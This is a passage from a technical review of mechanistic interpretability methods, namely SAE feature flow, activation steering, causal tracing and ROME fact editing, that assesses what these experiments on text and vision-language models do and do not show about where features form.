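To check the scores, Laptev and colleagues ran the model on web pages, short stories, mathematical texts and Python code. For each active feature, they recorded which of its best matches were active at the same token. The scores mostly agreed with these records. For example, features whose only active match was in the MLP tended to have a high s(M) and a low s(R). But for the largest group of features, none of the matches was active. A feature could also belong to different groups in different contexts.

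At layers 6, 12 and 18, removing the best-matching feature from the model's vectors switched the target feature off more often than removing a random one of the five best matches. In most cases, though, switching the target off required removing every active match. The test left out features that had no active match before removal.

Some of this success follows from arithmetic. If a match in the previous layer has an activation of 10 and a similarity of 0.9 to the target, removing it reduces the vector's component along the target's direction by 9 before the layer computes anything. The removals therefore support the label "inherited", but they are weaker evidence that similar directions show what a layer used to compute something new.

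### Transitions that similarity misses

A layer can combine features whose directions don't resemble the result. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, searched for such cases in Pythia-160M, a small text model. They looked for triples consisting of a feature s in the residual stream after layer 7, a feature u in the MLP output of layer 8, and a target t in the residual stream after layer 8. They ranked the triples by how much more active t was when s and u occurred together than their separate effects would predict:

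score = (E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]) / standard deviation of t

E is an average over tokens. If t averages 6 when s and u are both active, 2 when s is active, 1.5 when u is active and 0.5 overall, the numerator is 6 − 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 3.

The researchers then removed u from the MLP's output at tokens where s and u were both active. They counted an effect as strong if the average activation of t changed by at least two standard deviations. They repeated the test between layers 21 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B, but only for the highest-ranked triples.

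| | Pythia-160M | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Triples with a strong effect | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Share of these where s and u both have a similarity to t below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Share where both are below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

Removing a feature that only weakly resembles the target can still have a large effect, because cosine similarity ignores how active the feature is. Removing a feature with a similarity of 0.2 and an activation of 30 changes the vector by 6 along the target's direction, while removing one with a similarity of 0.9 and an activation of 2 changes it by only 1.8.

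The figure of 88% overstates how often feature-flow analysis would be wrong. It is a percentage of triples, whereas Laptev and colleagues look for the best match for each target. If a target has ten strong triples and only one has high similarity, the analysis could still find a real source, but the other nine would count as misses. The figure also includes cases where removing u made t more active, and there is no reason to expect a feature that suppresses t to point in the same direction. It also depends on the cutoff, and Laptev and colleagues sometimes accept matches in the attention and MLP outputs with scores as low as 0.15.

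The experiment also doesn't show that t needs s and u together. Removing u shows that u matters at tokens where s is active, but u may matter just as much at other tokens. In a smaller test, Droste and colleagues removed s and measured u, which changed strongly in 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs. This suggests that s often acts on t through u, rather than in combination with it. To test for a combination, one could remove s while holding u at its original value.

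High similarity to a feature in the MLP's output remains a useful sign of a strong effect. In Pythia, 70.2% of the triples in which u and t had a similarity of at least 0.7 showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples. Low similarity is weak evidence either way about whether u contributed to t.

The missed transitions are a bigger problem for using similarity to trace what a feature was computed from than for using it to find where the feature first appears. In the invented model B, layer 10 computes each square's rank from the column numbers, and the direction for a rank needn't resemble the direction for any column. A low score for the previous layer would then be correct, because rank is new at layer 10, but the scores wouldn't show that rank was computed from columns.

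### Features missing from a dictionary

The label "newly written" has a different weakness. The previous layer may contain a feature that its dictionary lacks, because each dictionary is trained separately and keeps only the directions that helped it reconstruct its own layer. In model A, whose encoder supplies the ranks, rank is present at every backbone layer. If the layer 10 dictionary had a direction for "first in the row" and the layer 9 dictionary didn't, feature-flow analysis could wrongly place the feature's origin at layer 10.

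The attention results suggest that this problem is real. In Gemma 2 2B, where Laptev and colleagues trained the attention dictionaries themselves, few features had an active match in the attention output. In Llama 3.1 8B, where they used another group's dictionaries, such matches were common. The two models may differ, but Laptev and colleagues suspect that their own dictionaries weren't trained well enough.

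As a check, the researcher can record when the feature is active at layer 10 and train a linear probe to predict this from layer 9's vectors. If the probe is accurate on new pictures, the information was already available in linear form at layer 9, whatever the dictionary contains. Both studies traced features only through text, so applying their method to the squares would also require dictionaries trained on the vectors at visual tokens.

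### A backbone before and after visual training

Dictionaries can also help with the question of when training gave a model a feature, as opposed to where the feature arises in a single run. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, studied LLaVA-More, which connects a vision encoder to Llama 3.1 8B. They started from dictionaries trained on the original Llama and continued training them on LLaVA-More's vectors for 50,000 pairs of pictures and questions. Because each direction keeps its number, one can compare it before and after:

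c = cos(direction before, direction after)

The researchers trained several versions and used the one trained only on text positions, because the versions trained on visual tokens changed too much in early layers to compare reliably. They kept the quarter of directions with the lowest c, then discarded those that were hardly active when the model answered questions about pictures, which left about 5% of all features.

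To find spatial features among these, they compared how often each feature was active on questions containing words such as "left" or "behind" with how often it was active on questions in general. A feature might respond only to those words, so they also replaced the questions with prompts such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image" and kept only features that stayed active. This control is incomplete because the new prompts are still about positions.

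The researchers then removed individual features from the text positions and tested the model on the relations those features seemed to represent. For the six features they highlight, accuracy fell by 8 to 16 percentage points, with the largest drop for "above". Accuracy on general yes-or-no questions fell by less than one point, and removing random features from the same layers had little effect on the spatial questions. This is good evidence that the model uses these features.

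To find what activates the features, Naghashyar and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an exchange from gradients instead of running every exchange separately. In one form, the estimate for an attention head is

effect ≈ (altered activation − original activation) · gradient of the feature's strength

In the altered run, the visual tokens at the backbone's input were an average over many pictures. A few heads scored high, and some recurred across related features. For example, two heads in layer 13 were among the top three for both "in front of" and "at the back of". These heads probably help carry spatial information from the picture to the words, but the scores don't show whether the encoder or the backbone formed the relation. Naghashyar and colleagues call for more detailed ablation and steering studies to confirm causality.

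The evidence that visual training produced the spatial features is weaker. Selecting the quarter of features with the lowest similarities always yields features labeled as changed, however small the changes are. A direction may also rotate because its dictionary has seen new data, even if the model would have represented those data the same way before visual training. The researchers' control, a dictionary trained from random starting weights, doesn't separate the effect of new data from that of visual training. Another control could continue training the original dictionaries on the original Llama's vectors for the same questions, without pictures. Directions that rotated only with LLaVA-More's vectors would be better candidates for an effect of visual training.

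Even a real rotation wouldn't mean that the feature was absent before. Llama may already have had a direction that represented "above" in sentences, and visual training may have adjusted it so that pictures could activate it too.

### Multimodal models and their text-only backbones

Giving the same text to a language model and to its multimodal version avoids having to match dictionaries. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo and their vision-trained versions, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral. The models had to count the rectangles and trapeziums in a drawing, given either the drawing or the Python code that produced it, which listed the coordinates of each line in shuffled order.

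Both multimodal models did far better with the drawing than with the code. Given only the code, they did about as well as the models without visual training. Singh and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the number of each shape from the models' vectors for the code. These probes did better than probes trained on a randomly initialized model, but they did about equally well on models with and without visual training. So visual training didn't noticeably improve how these models represented shapes described in text.

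Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to produce, from the code for a drawing, the internal vectors that a frozen copy produced from the drawing itself. This raised the model's accuracy on code for drawings with up to eight shapes, although the training drawings had no more than four. Failure after ordinary visual training therefore doesn't mean that the backbone can't learn to form the representation.

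The study does not show what the backbone learned to do at visual tokens, because the comparison used only text. Visual training could have taught Pixtral's backbone to compute the order of squares in pictures without changing how it handles coordinates in code.

Song and colleagues found larger differences on a task closer to object order. They described rows and columns of two or three objects in words and asked where one object stood relative to another. Nine of the ten multimodal models did better than their text-only backbones. Pixtral scored 90.1% against 75.6%, InternVL3.5-8B 94.7% against 85.8%, and the Mistral version of LLaVA-1.6 63.8% against 44.9%. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 83.1% against its backbone's 85.8%. The descriptions stated the order directly, while the models in Singh and colleagues' task had to assemble shapes from coordinates. This may explain why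 only Song and colleagues found a benefit.

For Pixtral, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.6, Song and colleagues also swapped two objects in the description and then restored the original vectors at the objects' names. At the best layer, this brought back the original answer in about 95% of cases in the multimodal models and 73% in the text-only backbones.

This difference shows that the models use the information at those words differently. It doesn't show that visual training created the feature, because restoring the vectors usually worked in the text-only backbones too. The same location signal can produce different recovery rates if later layers give it different weight. Suppose restoring the names adds a location signal of strength 4 in both models, and the run with the swapped description favours the wrong answer by 2 points. If the later layers multiply the signal by 0.4, it adds 1.6 points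 and the model still gives the wrong answer. If they multiply it by 0.6, it adds 2.4 points, which is enough to recover the original answer.

Some of the difference may also come from how the models were compared. The multimodal models received a blank white image with the text, while the backbones received only the text. Song and colleagues kept only pairs that a model answered correctly in both versions and by a sufficient margin, so the two percentages may come from different sets of pairs.

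Other results from the same study are clearer evidence that the feature existed before visual training. Song and colleagues estimated a vector for each location from the words for the objects in the question. Swapping these vectors between the two objects switched the answer in 46% to 65% of cases in the three text-only backbones, at the best layer for each, while random vectors of the same length had much less effect. One of these backbones is Mistral Nemo, from which Pixtral was built, so Pixtral's backbone could represent and use object locations given in text before it had any visual training. This makes it more plausible that the backbone forms order from pictures, as Cui and colleagues concluded, but it may not use the same computation on visual tokens as on sentences.

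To test whether visual training created the ability to form order from pictures, a researcher could keep Pixtral's encoder and projector but restore Mistral Nemo's original weights in the backbone, a few layers at a time. If restoring layers 1 to 8 removed the order of the squares from the visual tokens but left their colours intact, visual training must have changed those layers in a way that the computation needs. If the order survived with all the original weights restored, the backbone could already do its part in forming that order before visual training.

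## Whether steering or editing confirms a location

If changing a model's vectors at one site repairs its mistakes, it is tempting to conclude that the feature forms there. The usual way to make such a change is steering, in which an experimenter adds a chosen vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to a site's vectors and lets the rest of the model run. If h(x) is the site's normal state for input x and g is everything the model computes afterwards, the output is

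ŷ = g(h(x) + αv)

The result of steering the final token depends on h(x), but not on how the model produced h(x). Steering there therefore can't distinguish the invented models A and B, and neither can an exchange at the same token.

Steering can work even at a layer before the model forms the feature. Suppose an experimenter adds "third" to the red square's visual tokens and "first" to the blue square's at layer 0 of the backbone, each with strength 2. In model A, the encoder supplies ranks, so red's tokens already contain "first" with strength 1. In model B, red's tokens contain no rank yet, but the inserted "third" stays in the residual stream, and layer 10 adds "first" with strength 1. In both models, red's tokens end up with more "third" than "first", and blue's with more "first" than "third". If the later layers follow the stronger signal, both models answer blue instead of red, even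 though B doesn't form any rank itself until ten layers after the edit.

### Amplifying order in the encoder's output

Cui and colleagues used steering to correct mistakes on COCO-spatial, a set of 440 items based on everyday photographs. Each item asks whether one object is left or right of another, or above or below it. The researchers took the directions their position probes had learned from objects' visual tokens and added them to every visual token at the backbone's input. This corrected 40.2% of Gemma 3's errors and 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, while random directions corrected 9.6% and 13.1%.

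These figures use the best strength for each item, which one can only choose by knowing the right answer. With a single strength for all items, the probe directions corrected 26.8% and 42.6%. In a stricter test, the researchers chose the strength on about 70% of the errors and applied it to the rest:

| Model and axis | Corrected by probe directions | Corrected by random directions |
|---|---|---|
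| Qwen2-VL-2B, horizontal | 10 of 31 (32.3%) | 5 of 31 (16.1%) |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, vertical | 8 of 21 (38.1%) | 4 of 21 (19.0%) |
| Gemma 3, horizontal | 9 of 41 (22.0%) | 7 of 41 (17.1%) |
| Gemma 3, vertical | 6 of 21 (28.6%) | 0 of 21 (0%) |

Together, the probe directions corrected 33 of 114 errors and the random ones 16. The effect is probably real, but for horizontal questions in Gemma 3 it is too small to distinguish from chance. The gap was clearer on the composite photographs from What'sUp, where the probe directions corrected 15 of Qwen2-VL-2B's 33 held-out errors and 78 of Gemma's 134. Random directions corrected none of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors and 17 of Gemma's.

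All these tests cover only items the model had got wrong, so they can't detect mistakes that steering introduces on items it had got right. When the researchers reran all 440 items at a fixed steering strength of 6, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%, but Gemma's rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%. Steering corrected 22.6% of Gemma's errors and made 18.5% of its correct answers wrong.

"Amplification" is also a misleading name for the edit. Every visual token receives the same vector, so the difference between the tokens of two objects, h₁ and h₂, doesn't change:

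(h₁ + αv) − (h₂ + αv) = h₁ − h₂

The edit therefore adds no information about which object is where. It must help indirectly, for example by changing how much the later layers use the picture or by offsetting a bias towards one answer. Offsetting a bias could explain some of the results. When Cui and colleagues tried the method on whether one object was on or under another, 53 of Gemma's 55 errors were on pictures where the right answer was "on". Pushing the model towards "on" could correct almost all of these errors whatever the picture showed. The researchers acknowledge that they effectively tested the direction on only one label.

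They conclude from the COCO-spatial results that order information from the vision encoder also dominates in natural scenes. But another of their experiments shows why a successful repair isn't enough to establish this. When they asked Qwen2-VL-2B to reason step by step, it corrected 65.3% of its errors, although the prompt doesn't affect the encoder's output. Apart from lucky guesses, that output must already have contained what the model needed to answer those questions. If a repair showed where a fault lay, steering would place the fault in the encoder's output, while the change of prompt would place it in how the backbone used that output. Step-by-step prompting also made 18.2% of Qwen2-VL-2B's correct answers wrong and lowered Gemma's overall accuracy to 46.4%.

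### What the direction encodes

In Qwen2-VL-2B, the direction from a probe trained on horizontal relations corrected 33% of vertical errors, nearly as many as the 35% that a vertical probe corrected. Random directions corrected 1.9%. This suggests that the horizontal probe's direction doesn't encode a specific position such as "on the left", since that shouldn't help with questions about above and below.

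Cui and colleagues suggest that the two axes share a component for "first" and "second". Such a component would fit a representation of order better than one of coordinates. But the horizontal probe recognized "above" and "below" only slightly better than chance, so any shared component must be a small part of what it learned. Because the edit is the same at every token, the transfer could also come from a less specific effect that helps with both axes.

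Steering seems unlikely to increase the model's use of the picture in general. At a strength of 6, accuracy on non-spatial questions fell by up to five percentage points, on all seven question sets for Qwen2-VL-2B and on six of the seven for Gemma. Steering may instead change how the model chooses between two spatial words. One could test this by reporting how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it spoils, separately for "left", "right", "above" and "below". Accuracy should improve for both words on each axis if the direction strengthens order information, but for one word at the expense of the other if it offsets a bias.

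Steering also corrected errors about whether one object is in front of or behind another, a relation whose origin the study didn't examine. In Qwen2-VL-2B, directions trained on this relation corrected 70% of 20 held-out errors, while random directions corrected 30%. Steering can therefore succeed even when no one has found where the model forms the relation.

### Steering the words of the question

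Song and colleagues steered a later site, the words for the two objects in the question. They swapped the two objects' location vectors, as in the tests on the text-only backbones, but this time the models saw a picture. At the best layer, the swap switched the answer in 75.0% of cases in LLaVA-1.6, 93.8% in InternVL3.5 and 87.5% in Pixtral. Random vectors and location vectors with shuffled labels had much weaker effects.

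Yet an object's location can't originate in these words, because the question's wording is the same wherever the objects are. The location must come from the visual tokens, so steering succeeds here at a site that carries the location but doesn't form it.

Steering along the direction that separates target from reference helped both LLaVA-1.6 and Pixtral on real photographs. For Pixtral, the researchers had chosen the layer and strength on synthetic scenes. On What'sUp photographs, its accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85.0%, and the share of role-reversed pairs with both answers correct rose from 69.1% to 72.3%. That share rose in all nine combinations of model and input, though by only half a point in InternVL3.5 with pictures. It rose most in Mistral Nemo, Pixtral's text-only backbone, from 50.0% to 58.8% when the scene was described in words. Because steering helped there without a vision encoder,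 the improvement can't show where a model forms order from a picture.

Pixtral's answers improve both when Cui and colleagues change its visual embeddings and when Song and colleagues change the words of the question. The embeddings and the words can't both be the origin of the same feature, but they can both lie on one route to the answer. If an early signal affects the answer only through a later one, the right change to the later signal must also affect the answer. We should therefore expect edits at the later site to succeed wherever the feature forms.

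Location and role are also different features, and strengthening one can make up for weakness in the other. Suppose a model compares the objects' locations, multiplies the result by a role signal, and has a bias towards the wrong answer:

score for the right answer = r · d − b

Here r is the strength of the role signal, d is the difference between the represented locations and b is the bias. If r = 1, d = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the score is −0.1 and the model answers wrongly. Raising r to 1.5 makes the score 0.15, and so does raising d to 0.75. Lowering b to 0.4 makes it 0.1. Each change corrects the answer, so the success of one doesn't show which quantity caused the error.

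### Comparing layers by how well steering works

A researcher might hope to find where a concept is encoded by steering each layer in turn. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* for objects, visual styles, emotions and abstract concepts such as justice. They ran six models on pictures with and without a concept and averaged the difference in the final token's vector over 100 pairs. They then added this average to one layer at a time and recorded how often the model mentioned the concept.

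Steering worked mainly in a few layers for objects, while its success was spread across more layers for abstract concepts. Deng and colleagues conclude that knowledge of objects is localized in the network and abstract concepts are distributed. They measure the spread with an index that is 1 if every layer has the same effect and close to 0 if nearly all the effect comes from one layer. The table gives the index, averaged over the six models, for three measures of the effect.

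| Measure of the effect | Objects | Abstract concepts |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model mentions the concept | 0.071 | 0.429 |
| Similarity of the output to the concept | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Increase in the score of the concept's word | 0.932 | 0.942 |

Only the first measure shows a clear contrast between the two kinds of concept. Both look highly localized by the second measure and spread across almost the whole network by the third. The profile also depends on the steering strength. When the researchers multiplied the vector by five, steering still often succeeded in middle layers, but its success dropped sharply in the last ones.

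These results show where steering with a certain strength makes the model produce certain words, but not where the model first recognized a cat or a scene of justice, because the vectors come from the final token, which gets its information about the picture from the visual tokens. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes each concept corresponds to a single direction, which may not hold for highly abstract concepts. They also acknowledge that they infer internal mechanisms from behaviour and tested only a few architectures.

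### Editing facts at layers that do not store them

The same question arose earlier for text models, where editing permanently changes the weights. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether finding where a model stores a fact helps predict where an edit will succeed. They used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter text model, and 652 facts that it completed correctly.

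To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a restoring exchange in which the altered run has noise added to the words for the subject, such as "Paris". The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability of the right answer that comes back when they restore the original signals in five neighbouring layers. To edit the fact, they used ROME, a method that alters one weight matrix so that the subject leads to a new, false answer. They scored each edit as

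rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97 / 0.98, or about 0.99.

They then fitted a regression that predicts the score from the edited layer and the tracing effect at that layer:

rewrite score = a_layer + b_layer · tracing effect + error

The term a_layer accounts for some layers being easier to edit than others, whatever the fact. The term b_layer measures whether edits at a given layer work better for facts that tracing locates there. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance beyond what the layer explained.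 Tracing and edit success were most clearly related when the edit had to restore the right answer when the subject was noised, a task designed to resemble tracing.

Hase and colleagues conclude that finding the layers that carry a fact, as tracing aims to do, is a different problem from finding a good place to edit the model's output. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit at one layer can override information from others.

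ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little for tracing to predict. This could explain the low figure in the first regression, but not in the others. Across all the combinations of method and goal, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, so tracing had plenty of room to improve the prediction. Tracing may also measure location too crudely to predict anything about a single fact. Noise in the measurement would hide a real relation, so the low figures don't prove that location is irrelevant to editing. The study is also limited to short factual prompts in two text models, and changing weights isn't the same as steering a vision-language model. Even so, its results are a clear reason not to infer from a successful edit that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

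### Traced layers that move with the wording

Later examples suggest that the measurement is indeed crude. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, present a tool for exploring such edits and use it to trace facts in GPT2-XL. They worded the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in three ways:

| Wording before "Paris" | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
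| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

For the Space Needle in Seattle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14, so someone who used one prompt to choose which layer to edit would choose a different layer after rewording it. But these are illustrative cases, and Benz and colleagues say that the results tended towards a similar region of the model and need further study. The model may also process different wordings differently. If several neighbouring layers have almost equal effects, a small change could move the highest value from one to another, so it would be safer to report the effects at every layer for several wordings.

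Another example from Benz and colleagues shows that an edit may leave the original computation unchanged. In the unedited model, "South", for "South Africa", becomes the top candidate for Elon Musk's birthplace at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 to make the answer "Germany", "Germany" becomes the top candidate at layer 24. They infer that the model processes the inserted fact differently from the one it learned in training. If this is common, a successful edit often creates a new route to the answer and reveals little about the original one.

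### What successful steering establishes

Steering that changes the answer in the expected way shows that later layers can use the inserted signal, which a probe alone can't show. Controls matter because many disturbances can change an answer.

Steering with random vectors of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. A direction for another feature that the model uses, such as colour, would be a stricter control, since later layers are likely to respond to it more than to a random vector. The experimenter should fix the strength on separate data and rerun every item, including those the model had answered correctly. The strength should also stay within the range of real inputs. On the What'sUp composites, a strength of 13 worked best for Qwen2-VL-2B, but it lowered the model's accuracy on GQA, a general set of picture questions, by 16 percentage points.

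Edits are most informative when the experimenter can predict a particular wrong answer. For the row of squares, an experimenter could add the difference between "right" and "left" to the red square's strip and subtract it from the blue square's. If the later layers read the direction as position, the model should answer "blue" when asked about the square to the left of green, but still name the squares' colours correctly. To learn whether the later layers read order or coordinates, the experimenter would still need pictures in which the row moves but its order stays the same.
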